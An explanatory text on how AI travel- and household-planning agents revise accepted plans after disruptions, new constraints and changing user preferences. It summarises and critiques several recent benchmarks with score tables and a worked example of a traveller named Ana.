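
Suppose Ana has accepted a plan for her weekend in Chicago, and two days before she leaves, the airline cancels her flight. A *disruption* is an outside event like this, which makes part of an accepted plan impossible. Ana still wants the same things from her trip, but the agent must now decide how much of the accepted plan to keep.

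Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, write the agent's task as

f(q, P, Δ, K′) → P′, ⊥ or fail

- q is the user's original request.
- P is the plan the user accepted.
- Δ is the set of disruptions.
- K′ is the environment after the disruptions, such as the list of flights still running.
- P′ is a complete revised plan that meets every requirement.
- ⊥ is a correct report that no plan can meet the request any more.
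- fail is any other result, such as a timeout or an invalid plan.

A search that finds nothing counts as a failure, because a suitable option may still exist. The agent also can't make the problem easier by dropping one of Ana's requirements without telling her.

### Three ways to respond

- *Replanning* means making a new plan from the request and the updated environment, without using the old plan.
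- *Repair* means keeping the old plan's structure. The agent finds the step that no longer works, replaces the part of the plan that contains it, and replaces a larger part only if that fails.
- *Editing* means adding, replacing or deleting individual items and leaving the rest alone.

In *Plan stability* (2006), Fox, Gerevini and colleagues compared replanning with repair and argued that a new plan should stay close to the old one. They measured the difference between two plans by counting the steps that appear in only one of them. According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), they showed that repair could produce a new plan faster than replanning, and with fewer changes.

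A new plan can meet all of Ana's requirements and still be worse for her than a slightly changed version of the old one. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) gives several reasons to stay close to an old plan. Other people may have arranged their own plans around it, someone may have paid for part of it in advance, and someone has to check or explain every change. Ana may have told a friend where to meet her and paid a deposit on the hotel, and she has already checked that the restaurants serve food she can eat.

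### Ana's cancelled flight

Ana's itinerary has 12 items: Friday's flight; a car from the airport; the hotel; Saturday's breakfast, museum, lunch and dinner; Sunday's breakfast, conservatory and lunch; a car to the airport; and the flight home.

If there is another flight an hour later, the agent can change only the flight and the car that meets it, which keeps 10 of the 12 items, or 83%. An agent that plans from scratch might find the same flight but choose a slightly cheaper hotel in another part of the city. It would then have to change both breakfasts, Saturday's dinner and the car back to the airport. With seven changes, the new plan keeps only 5 of the 12 items, or 42%. Both plans are feasible, but the second gives Ana five more changes to check and may cost her the deposit.

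The smaller change isn't always better, though. Suppose the only seat left on Friday is on a flight that lands just before midnight, and Ana gets to bed at about 1:30. Changing only the flight and the car keeps 83% of the plan, but it leaves breakfast at 8:00 and the museum at 9:30. Ana tires easily, so such an early start could spoil her whole Saturday. A better revision would also move breakfast to 10:30 and the museum to the afternoon. If a change of time counts as a change, this revision keeps only 67% of the plan, so an agent that tries to preserve as many items as possible would choose the first revision, which is worse for Ana.

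### How well models adapt a disrupted trip

Karmakar, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *TripTide*, test this kind of revision on 1,000 trips of three, five or seven days from the TripCraft benchmark. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested possible disruptions, such as a closed restaurant, an unsafe hotel or a traveller's fatigue. Human annotators then chose one for each trip and wrote a revised plan. The disruptions have three levels of severity:

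- *Step-level* disruptions affect one activity (385 trips).
- *Day-level* disruptions affect a whole day (359 trips).
- *Plan-level* disruptions affect several days or the whole route (256 trips).

Half of the travellers are "Flexi-Venturers", who don't mind how much of the plan changes. The other half are "Plan-Bound" and accept changes only in proportion to the disruption. If a restaurant closes, a Plan-Bound traveller wants a different restaurant and the rest of the day left as it was. The agent should therefore treat how much change a user will accept as another preference.

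Karmakar and colleagues check the revised plan against TravelPlanner's constraints and record whether it deals with the disruption. They also measure how far it departs from the original in three ways:

- *Purpose* compares the two plans' average similarity to the traveller's profile, using TripCraft's comparison of place names.
- *Place* compares how close the stops in each plan are to public transport.
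- *Order* is the edit distance between the two sequences of stops, divided by the length of the longer one. Replacing one stop out of five gives 20%.

The table shows results for the three models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and lower is better in the last three columns.

| Model and trip length | Met all constraints | Dealt with disruption | Change in purpose | Change in place | Change in order |
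|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 3 days | 29.4 | 89.5 | 0.34 | 1.22 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o, 5 days | 42.0 | 81.8 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, 7 days | 32.5 | 79.8 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 3 days | 30.0 | 97.7 | 0.67 | 5.94 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 5 days | 29.1 | 82.0 | 0.04 | 1.25 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 7 days | 16.3 | 88.7 | 1.24 | 2.10 | 24.0 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3 days | 18.3 | 75.9 | 26.27 | 3.32 | 26.6 |
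| Phi-4-mini, 5 days | 5.9 | 50.3 | 7.01 | 1.45 | 30.1 |
| Phi-4-mini, 7 days | 3.1 | 100.0 | 30.34 | 27.78 | 42.7 |

GPT-4o kept the stops in nearly the same order, while Qwen2.5 7B moved them around much more but handled more of the disruptions. An agent that returned the old plan untouched would get perfect scores in the last three columns, so those scores mean little for trips where the agent didn't fix the problem. Karmakar and colleagues conclude that models handle disruptions less well as trips get longer. GPT-4o's results fit this, but the other two models handled more disruptions on seven-day trips than on five-day ones.

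The measure of purpose is weak because it compares averages. An agent could replace every place in the plan and still score a perfect 0, as long as the new names were on average as similar to the profile as the old ones. On one five-day trip, the traveller liked Mexican and Italian food, and a long queue ruled out lunch at a taqueria. GPT-4o chose a French crêperie instead, yet its average change in purpose on five-day trips was only 0.02 points.

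The published results by severity are also hard to rely on. They give GPT-4o an average change in order of 82.4% for step-level disruptions, which make up 385 of the 1,000 trips. Those trips alone would put its overall average above 31%, but the table above has no figure for GPT-4o higher than 10.9%.

A model judge, Llama 3.1 8B, rated GPT-4o's revisions on a scale of 1 to 5. It gave the three-day plans the highest average rating, 3.64, and the five-day plans the lowest, although the five-day plans met all the constraints most often.

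Three human experts also reviewed 100 revised itineraries. They found that GPT-4o consistently identified what had gone wrong and often chose a sensible nearby replacement of the same kind. However, some of its fixes didn't solve the problem. For example, when darkness ruled out an evening tour of underground gardens, GPT-4o replaced it with a zoo visit at 19:30.

The experts also saw cases like Ana's late flight. After a very long journey, the planner sometimes postponed a meal but left the next day as full as before. In another case, it made the next day easier after a late arrival at the hotel. Changes like this can lower a plan's score for order, even though a tired traveller needs them.

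### Replanning, repair and editing compared

Yuan and colleagues ran one system of each kind on the same disrupted trips, which they built from Qi and colleagues' TREK benchmark:

- *LLM-Z3* replans. A language model reads the request once and turns it into structured requirements, and a solver called Z3 then builds a new itinerary. The system doesn't try to keep anything from the old plan.
- *IPyHOPPER* repairs and uses no language model. It treats the plan as a tree of tasks, so that "get to Chicago" might branch into a flight and a car. If the flight fails, it looks for another way to complete that branch. If there is none, it moves up the tree and replaces a larger branch.
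- *The iTIMO adapter* edits. A language model adds, replaces or deletes items in the itinerary, with a limited number of rounds to correct its mistakes.

Each of the 500 single disruptions removes one flight, hotel or attraction. A valid repair exists for 375 of them. In the other 125, the traveller insists on a hotel that is no longer available, and the system should report that the request is impossible. The 200 compound disruptions remove two or three things at once, and all of them can be repaired.

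A revised plan must pass TREK's checks on the request, budget, timing and type of traveller to count as a success. The share kept is an average over successful repairs only, and the token counts are averages per case.

| System and model | Single: success (%) | Single: plan kept (%) | Compound: success (%) | Compound: plan kept (%) | Compound: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Z3, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0 | 65 | 93.0 | 57 | 1,594 |
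| LLM-Z3, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6 | 65 | 85.5 | 57 | 1,086 |
| LLM-Z3, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0 | 65 | 84.0 | 57 | 1,173 |
| IPyHOPPER | 96.8 | 93 | 89.0 | 87 | 0 |
| iTIMO adapter, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8 | 93 | 67.0 | 86 | 67,631 |
| iTIMO adapter, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6 | 92 | 75.5 | 87 | 34,843 |
| iTIMO adapter, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0 | 92 | 67.0 | 86 | 39,182 |

On single disruptions, IPyHOPPER succeeded almost exactly as often as the best replanner, LLM-Z3 with Gemini, and kept far more of the plan. On the 346 single disruptions that both repaired, LLM-Z3 with Gemini made 6.8 changes on average and IPyHOPPER made one, so the difference isn't due to IPyHOPPER solving easier cases.

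The editor made few changes but used by far the most tokens, and it did worse when several things went wrong together. With Gemini, it repaired 46 of 50 trips that had lost a flight and a hotel, but only 19 of 50 that had also lost an attraction. The two groups used different itineraries, so the third loss may not explain all of the drop. IPyHOPPER usually took about two seconds, but it reached its five-minute limit on 12 of the 200 compound cases.

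An agent could combine two of these methods by trying a repair first and replanning if that fails. Of the 200 compound cases, LLM-Z3 with Gemini repaired 186 and IPyHOPPER repaired 178. Both repaired 167 of the same cases, so at least one of them repaired 197. For the repairable single disruptions, at least one succeeded in 373 of 375. The agent would need a reliable way to tell that a repair had failed, but a program can check most of these requirements.

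Yuan and colleagues never asked the solver to stay close to the old plan, so the low share that LLM-Z3 kept doesn't show that replanning has to discard so much. Talamadupula and colleagues had shown that a planner can stay close to an earlier plan if each item in it becomes a soft goal with a penalty for dropping it. The three systems also differed in how many options they could consider and how many attempts they had, so the results don't isolate the effect of the method.

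### Preserving items and preserving preferences

The successful repairs in this comparison hardly ever changed anything they didn't have to. IPyHOPPER averaged 2.23 changes on compound disruptions, exactly the average expected if each successful repair replaced only the missing items. The same is true of the editor with all three models. So the results show no sign of the kind of repair Ana needs after her late flight, where the agent also changes something that is still possible.

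The measure would not fully capture such a repair anyway. Yuan and colleagues record attractions by day, so a museum visit that moves from the morning to the afternoon counts as unchanged, and an agent neither gains nor loses points for giving Ana a lie-in.

Talamadupula and colleagues tested whether keeping a new plan similar to the old one also preserves what other people rely on. In a simulated warehouse, forklifts and other vehicles carried packages to be packed, until a vehicle broke down or a package fell off. Across 48 problems of increasing size, the researchers set the same planner to find a new plan quickly, keep as many of the old actions as possible, or break as few commitments as possible. A commitment was something another part of the warehouse relied on, such as the delivery of a package to a particular packer.

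The plans that kept the most actions generally broke the most commitments, even more than plans made from scratch. One reason is that the few changed actions could be the ones others relied on. The other is that an action the plan kept may no longer achieve its purpose after the situation has changed.

Both reasons apply to Ana. Suppose she has arranged to meet a friend at Saturday's dinner. If a new plan changes only that dinner, it keeps 11 of 12 items (92%), but she misses her friend. She may hardly notice a plan that changes both breakfasts and Sunday's lunch, even though it keeps only 75%. The museum visit after a late flight illustrates the second reason, since it stays in the plan but is no longer a gentle start to the day.

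A warehouse is very different from a holiday, and the experiment counted all commitments equally. Still, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that the share of items kept adequately measures what the user cares about. A better score would weight each item by how much the user would mind losing it. The agent would then have to infer those weights or ask the user, as it does for any other preference.

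### Constraints that emerge along the way

Sometimes an agent learns that a plan is unsuitable only after proposing it, even though nothing has gone wrong. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. Each task has hidden *world constraints* (there is no iron in the house) and hidden *user constraints* (the user is nervous about tools that get very hot). When a plan breaks any of them, a simulated user says which, and the agent tries again.

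A run ends when a plan meets every constraint, when the agent runs out of turns, or when the agent goes two turns in a row without breaking a new constraint, because it is then only repeating old mistakes. To count as accurate, the final plan must also score at least 4 out of 5 from model judges on each of four criteria: whether the tools are available, whether using them would have the intended effect, whether the plan would complete the task, and whether it is safe.

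In the main test, each task had about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints. The last two columns show how often per task an agent broke a constraint it had already been told about.

| Model | Accurate (%) | Met every constraint (%) | Repeated: world | Repeated: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.8 | 89.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.9 | 85.3 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3 | 90.2 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
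| GPT-5 nano | 42.4 | 67.8 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.5 | 77.0 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.5 | 91.2 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.3 | 83.7 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 17.9 | 80.1 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.3 | 73.6 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.4 | 82.4 | 0.24 | 0.61 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at finding a plan that nobody objected to, but only about a third of its runs ended with a plan that was also good enough to use. So an agent can give up the user's goal to satisfy their preferences, for example by suggesting a gentle, heat-free method that leaves the suit wrinkled.

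At every turn, Liu and colleagues then gave four models a list of all the constraints revealed so far. This typically raised the share of plans that met every constraint by 5 to 15 points, but accuracy rose by less than 3 points for three of the four. Forgetting constraints was therefore only part of the problem. In another test, they told the agents which qualities their plans lacked. Accuracy rose by about 10 points, but the share of plans that met every constraint fell by roughly 20 points for two proprietary models and 40 for two open ones. While acting on this feedback, the agents often broke constraints they had previously met.

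When the researchers used only one kind of constraint at a time, user constraints were consistently harder than world constraints. They suggest this is because a single preference can rule out many options. A world constraint such as "no iron" excludes one tool, while a preference such as "nothing very hot" also excludes a steamer and a hairdryer.

However, few people would have 22 objections to ways of smoothing a suit. Liu and colleagues created the constraints from tools language models had proposed, so the constraints are likely to rule out an agent's most obvious ideas. Agents also learn about a constraint only by breaking it, and the test gives them no credit for asking a good question. The test shows how well an agent recovers from objections, but it is weaker evidence of how many objections a real user would have.

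### When the user changes the plan

Users also change their minds. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIP-Bench*, test agents on long travel-planning conversations, with up to 15 messages from the user and more than 150 tool calls. The benchmark has 18 tools and an expanded version of the TripTailor data. DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the user. There are easy and medium tasks and four hard groups:

- In *long* conversations, the user reveals and changes requirements a little at a time.
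- In *rollback* conversations, the user asks for something impossible and later withdraws the request, two to four times in all.
- In *ambiguous* conversations, the user is vague and clarifies only if the agent asks or makes a mistake.
- In *merging* conversations, the user switches between two similar itineraries and may ask the agent to combine them.

A plan passes the strict test if it breaks no rules. The loose test still requires a feasible plan but allows up to two lapses in sensible planning and one broken user requirement. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model passed with its reasoning mode on. The hard groups use the loose test.

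| Model | Long | Rollback | Ambiguous | Merging | All tasks: loose | All tasks: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 18 | 20 | 36 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36 | 14 | 26 | 20 | 40.0 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28 | 10 | 22 | 18 | 32.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 0 | 26 | 12 | 23.3 | 6.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 20.3 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16 | 0 | 18 | 10 | 20.0 | 2.8 |
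| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Rollbacks were the hardest for most models, and no model passed the strict test on any of them. If Ana asks for a hotel on the lake, learns that it would exceed her budget and says to forget it, the agent should be able to return to its earlier plan. The published averages imply only about 50 tasks in each hard group, so small differences between models mean little.

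These scores could also be low simply because the trips were hard to plan. To test this, Shen and colleagues also gave agents all the requirements in a single message. On the two hardest groups, agents scored more than 20 points lower in conversation. The gap came mainly from requirements that involve the whole itinerary, such as visiting every attraction while it is open. Agents did about as well in conversation on local requirements, such as a hotel's cancellation policy, which they could meet without changing the rest of the plan.

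Training can reduce the problem. Before training, Qwen2.5 32B passed none of the easy or medium tasks, even on the loose test. Shen and colleagues first trained it on examples of successful conversations, then rewarded it at each turn for how much the plan improved since the previous turn, so that a careless revision earned no credit for the good plan it started from. The trained model passed 49% of easy tasks and 40% of medium ones on the loose test, compared with 42% and 16% for Gemini 3 Pro. On the strict test, it passed only 21% of easy tasks and 5% of medium ones.

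An agent can fail because a wish the user has withdrawn still influences it. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls this *intent drift*. In 627 test cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as conversations contained more information that the user had replaced or withdrawn. Eight models also gave fully correct answers significantly less often when they had to work out the final request from a changing conversation than when they received it directly.

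Zhang and colleagues address this by having the agent write down which requirements currently apply before it answers. On one set of tasks, this raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. A similar list helped accuracy much less in *AdaPlanBench*, perhaps because users there add constraints but never withdraw them. When Ana has changed her mind about the lake, the agent needs a record that leaves the lake out, because a list of everything she has said could mislead it.

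## Carrying preferences through planning, action and long use

Suppose Ana's agent plans a vegetarian dinner for Saturday, but the restaurant is full. The agent searches again without the vegetarian filter and books a table at a grill, losing a preference it had correctly included in its plan a few minutes earlier.

*Consistency over time* means that the agent follows a preference in its first plan, its tool calls, its updates to the plan and, months later, the next task. The agent also has to notice when the preference changes. If Ana starts eating fish, an agent that never offers her any is following an outdated preference.

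### Planning, acting and updating

Many tests cover only one of these stages. For example, the household agents in the Preference-based Planning benchmark wrote a plan and never had to revise it. *PDEU-Bench* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) scores three stages separately. The benchmark, introduced in September, has 214 tasks in 12 everyday domains and a sandbox with 94 tools. The request in each task doesn't mention the user's preferences, so the agent has to infer them from a record of 15 to 25 short past exchanges, where the user describes experiences and choices without stating a rule.

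Each run goes as follows:

1. The agent writes a plan before it can use any tool.
2. It makes a tool call and sees the result.
3. It updates the plan, even if the call failed, and then returns to step 2 until the task ends.

A judge then answers yes-or-no questions about each stage. The first plan passes the preference check if it covers all the relevant preferences and violates none. The tool calls pass if every call has the right values for the preferences that apply to it. The updates pass if every update keeps the preferences that still hold, revises the plan to match, applies those preferences in the next actions and adds no violation.

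The judge also checks the quality of the first plan and of each update, for instance whether the steps are in a workable order and still lead to the goal. The *joint* score is the share of tasks that pass on both preferences and quality. All figures in the table are percentages, and the first three columns show preference adherence.

| Model | First plan | Tool calls | Updates | First plan: joint | Updates: joint |
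|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.1 | 85.6 | 34.2 | 60.3 | 13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.5 | 91.6 | 21.9 | 44.5 | 7.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 81.5 | 93.3 | 8.6 | 59.6 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.8 | 67.9 | 17.8 | 59.6 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.7 | 72.6 | 11.6 | 56.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48.6 | 74.7 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26.7 | 93.4 | 13.0 | 17.1 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23.3 | 90.7 | 18.5 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
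| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 32.7 | 72.0 | 30.9 | 13.1 | 11.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 39.0 | 55.4 | 33.8 | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 57.9 | 18.7 | 29.9 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.8 | 93.5 | 6.2 | 17.8 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.5 | 71.6 | 8.2 | 21.9 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.4 | 72.3 | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 41.8 | 70.4 | 17.1 | 25.3 | 3.4 |
| Average | 51.5 | 77.5 | 18.8 | 31.9 | 7.0 |

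On average, the agents respected the user's preferences in 52% of cases for first plans, 78% for tool calls and 19% for updates. GPT-5.6 Terra did best overall, but its updates respected preferences in only about a third of cases. None of the 15 models tested is among the strongest of late 2026.

Lai and colleagues apparently tested most of the models only on the benchmark's 146 hard tasks, since most of these scores are multiples of 1/146. This probably makes little difference, because the two models they also tested on the easy tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiMo V2.5 Pro, did about as well on those as on the hard ones.

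Annotators sorted the errors of two models into four types. The table shows the percentage of failed runs with each type of error, and one run could have several types.

| Error | DeepSeek V4 Pro: first plan | Tool calls | Updates | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: first plan | Tool calls | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out a preference | 43.9 | 23.4 | 79.9 | 75.0 | 22.2 | 81.3 |
| Went against a preference | 10.7 | 38.3 | 89.3 | 18.1 | 32.6 | 91.0 |
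| Forgot the goal | 7.5 | – | 86.0 | 53.5 | – | 88.2 |
| Made a logical error | 47.2 | – | 93.5 | 78.5 | – | 92.4 |

In first plans, the agents left preferences out far more often than they went against them. When updating plans, they did both in most failed runs. They also usually lost track of the goal. Much of the trouble with updates therefore has little to do with the individual user and comes from the agents being bad at revising plans in general.

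### What the 19% means

A case passes the update test only if every update in it passes. An agent that gets each of seven independent updates right 80% of the time would pass about 21% of cases, because 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21. An average of 19% could therefore come from agents that get most of their updates right.

This rule can't by itself explain the gap between updates and tool calls, because a case passes the tool-call test only if every call passes. Each attempted call also leads to an update, so a run has about as many of one as of the other. If every step had the same independent chance of success, the average scores would imply these rates for single steps:

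| Steps in a case | Each tool call right | Each update right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 57% |
| 7 | 96% | 79% |
| 10 | 97% | 85% |

Updates would still be clearly worse, but for seven steps the gap would be 18 points instead of 59. Part of the remaining gap may be because an update has to meet four conditions on preferences, while a call only needs the right values. An agent that met each condition 94% of the time, independently, would get only about 78% of its updates right.

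The steps are unlikely to be independent, though. If an agent drops Ana's diet in its second update, the diet will probably still be missing in the third. With seven updates per case, a 19% pass rate could mean that 88% of updates were right (if each failed case had one bad update) or that only 19% were (if every update in a failed case was bad). Lai and colleagues don't give the number of updates per task, so their figures can't narrow this range.

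The number of updates may also vary between models. An agent that gives up after two tool calls has two updates to get right, while one that makes ten has ten. This might help explain why DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the older models, has the highest joint score for updates.

The 19% does mean that in about four cases out of five, at least one update got the user's preferences wrong. Whether that matters to the user depends on what the agent does next. If it drops Ana's diet from the plan, she loses nothing as long as it restores the diet before booking anything, but her evening is spoiled if it pays for the steakhouse first.

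### Reminders, retrieval and memory

In these tests, the agent received the whole record of past exchanges. Lai and colleagues then tried six ways of making better use of it:

- A *reminder* tells the agent, before each stage, to recall and follow the user's preferences.
- *Retrieval* gives the agent the three past exchanges most relevant to the task.
- *Retrieval with a profile* adds a description of the user drawn from the whole record.
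- *MemoryBank* adds summaries of past exchanges to the material that the system searches.
- *PersonaAgent* takes retrieval with a profile and adds outside knowledge about the task.
- *Agentic memory* keeps a profile that the agent itself revises after every turn.

The table gives joint scores for plans and updates, and preference adherence for tool calls, all as percentages.

| Method | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: first plan | Updates | Tool calls | DeepSeek V4 Flash: first plan | Updates | Tool calls |
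|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record only | 4.1 | 6.2 | 90.7 | 17.8 | 2.1 | 93.5 |
| Reminder | 7.5 | 6.8 | 69.9 | 30.1 | 13.0 | 63.0 |
| Retrieval | 13.7 | 3.4 | 75.3 | 34.2 | 3.4 | 92.6 |
| Retrieval with a profile | 29.5 | 7.5 | 69.2 | 30.8 | 4.1 | 87.3 |
| MemoryBank | 26.0 | 14.4 | 71.3 | 39.0 | 1.4 | 92.4 |
| PersonaAgent | 42.7 | 20.5 | 82.9 | 46.6 | 1.4 | 83.7 |
| Agentic memory | 39.0 | 21.9 | 70.5 | 28.8 | 3.4 | 86.9 |

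Every method improved the first plan for both models but lowered adherence in tool calls. For updates, the best method depended on the model. Agentic memory more than tripled Gemini's score but barely helped DeepSeek, which did best with a simple reminder.

Oddly, better plans led to worse tool calls. This may be because retrieval and summaries lose details that a call needs, such as an exact price limit. But that would not explain why the reminder, which left the whole record in place, caused the largest drop of all with DeepSeek.

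The drop may also occur because a better plan gives the agent more chances to fail. An agent that forgets to plan Ana's dinner never searches for a restaurant, so it can't leave out the vegetarian filter. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's results fit this explanation. When it was given only the whole record, its first plans respected the user's preferences just 23% of the time, but its tool calls passed 91% of the time. Counting the calls to which a preference applied would show how much of the drop this explains.

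### Years of orders

*PDEU-Bench* covers one task per run. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows simulated users over a series of tasks. The benchmark, introduced in May, has 56 users and 819 tasks involving deliveries, local services and travel. Each user has 10 to 20 tasks in a fixed order, with more of the user's history added between tasks. The average history covers more than four years and has about 2,100 events, including searches, orders, reviews and conversations.

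Over time, the average user gains about 36 preferences, drops eight and modifies five. Some changes never show up directly in the history, such as when preferences tied to a pregnancy lapse after it ends. About a fifth of recorded behaviour is misleading, including orders placed for other people and signs of interests that soon fade.

Chen and colleagues ran every task four times under three conditions:

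- *Full history* puts the whole record in front of the agent.
- *Summary* gives it only a written account of the user, which the model rewrites as new history arrives.
- *Retrieval* gives it up to eight passages that resemble the request.

The summary and the eight passages have about the same maximum length. The table covers some of the models with reasoning switched on. It gives the average percentage of successful runs and the percentage of tasks that succeeded in all four runs.

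| Model | Full history: average | All four | Summary: average | All four | Retrieval: average | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3 | 33.7 | 45.4 | 25.9 | 43.0 | 29.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 47.4 | 27.0 | 42.8 | 22.5 | 33.9 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.2 | 29.5 | 44.9 | 25.5 | 43.0 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5 | 44.1 | 22.6 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 41.0 | 23.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.7 | 19.7 | 39.7 | 17.8 | 37.4 | 18.6 |
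| o3 | 40.3 | 16.9 | 40.1 | 15.4 | 36.2 | 15.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 39.4 | 21.3 | 35.2 | 15.0 | 32.8 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1 | 10.9 | 37.8 | 13.8 | 32.0 | 10.9 |
| o4-mini | 21.0 | 4.7 | 27.0 | 7.3 | 26.1 | 9.1 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that most models do worse when they rely on memory. They tested 27 set-ups, including some models both with and without reasoning. Retrieval lowered the average score in 17 set-ups, but the summary raised it in 14. Both methods lowered the scores of the six best set-ups. Weak models seem to benefit more from a shorter text than they suffer from the missing detail, while strong models can already find what they need in the full history.

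In 25 of the 27 set-ups, more tasks succeeded in all four runs with retrieval than with the summary, even though retrieval's average was usually lower. This may be because a search of fixed records returns much the same passages every time, while a model can write a different summary on each run. Someone who relies on an agent every week might reasonably prefer the more predictable method.

Even when Chen and colleagues supplied the true preferences, the DeepSeek models reached only 52.7% and the Claude models 51.2%. So for these everyday orders, using a preference is about as big an obstacle as inferring it.

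Scores also fell over a user's first ten tasks. Chen and colleagues blame longer histories and, where the agent relies on memory, errors that build up each time the memory is rewritten. The tasks may also get harder, because users gain nearly five preferences for each one they drop.

One simulated user shows how a memory method can lose a preference. She gave up spicy food for light Cantonese dishes in March and developed a passion for durian that summer. In September she asked for a Cantonese sweet soup but didn't mention her long-standing preference for shops rated at least 4.3. Two shops sold the same durian soup, one rated 5.0 and the other 4.0. With the full history or the summary, the agent ordered from the 5.0 shop. With retrieval, it found her love of durian but not her rating limit, and it ordered from the 4.0 shop without checking. A search for passages about sweet soup is unlikely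 to return a rule about ratings. It also can't discount old habits, and its top match for her craving was a spicy Sichuan order from 2023.

### Ana orders fish once

Some changes are easy to follow because the user announces them. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, includes a film fan who likes the director Nicholas Ray in session 21 and adds James Stewart in session 67. The user drops Ray in session 87 and replaces Stewart with Joan Crawford in session 103, so by session 132 only Crawford should be treated as a current preference.

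Behaviour is harder to interpret. Suppose Ana has ordered only vegetarian food for two years, then orders grilled fish. She may have started eating fish, or she may have bought it for a friend. An agent that never updates its record of her preferences will miss a real change, but if it updates too readily, it will offer her fish from now on because of a single order.

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, describe the general solution as a belief that the agent revises with each observation, while allowing for the chance that the user has changed. For Ana's fish, it comes down to

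P(C | fish) = P(fish | C) P(C) / [P(fish | C) P(C) + P(fish | not C) P(not C)]

where C means that Ana now eats fish. Say the agent starts with a 2% chance that she has changed. If she has, 30% of her orders will include fish, and if she hasn't, 3% still will, because she sometimes orders for others. (All three numbers are invented.) One fish order then raises the chance of a real change from 2% to

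0.30 × 0.02 / (0.30 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98) ≈ 17%

A second fish order raises the chance to 67%, and a third raises it to 95%. If three vegetarian orders follow the first fish order instead, the chance falls back to 7%. So after one fish order, the agent should remember the order but not yet act on it.

In these figures, each order counts as separate evidence. But if the same friend stays all weekend and eats fish three times, the three orders give the agent only one piece of evidence. Details such as two main courses or an unfamiliar delivery address can help the agent recognize that an order may include food for someone else.

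How sure the agent should be also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Serving fish to a vegetarian is much worse than serving vegetables to someone who would have enjoyed fish. If it is ten times as bad, the agent should choose fish for her only when it is more than 91% sure, which takes three orders. It could also ask her once, which would take a moment and improve every dinner after that.

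Other methods use simpler rules. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) compares a user's recent average with their long-run average and treats a large difference as a sign that their preferences have changed. It tracks preferences about how replies are written, including length and formality, but the same idea could apply to meals. The length of the window matters because one fish dinner is a fifth of Ana's last five orders but a fiftieth of her last fifty.

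Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built the users in their benchmark, *PersonaMem-v3*, from more than a million anonymised social-media events, and used a points system to decide which patterns were real preferences. A deliberate action, such as a like, adds one point to a preference, and a passive one, such as lingering on a post, adds half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points from deliberate actions or 50 from passive ones, while a short-term interest needs three. Isolated contradictions count as noise.

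One fish dinner would fall well short of these thresholds. But the users in that data average more than 4,000 events a month, while Ana might take half a year to order 20 fish dinners. The thresholds suit a social feed but would make a food-ordering agent far too slow to adapt.

### Remembering a change and acting on it

Lu and colleagues' own system gives each memory four parts: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations it covers and its status. The status shows whether the claim is active, replaced by a newer preference or withdrawn by the user. Ana's fish order might be stored as "ordered grilled fish; one order; that dinner only; active", next to a separate active record that she is vegetarian. The agent keeps both records but doesn't use the fish order when planning her next meal.

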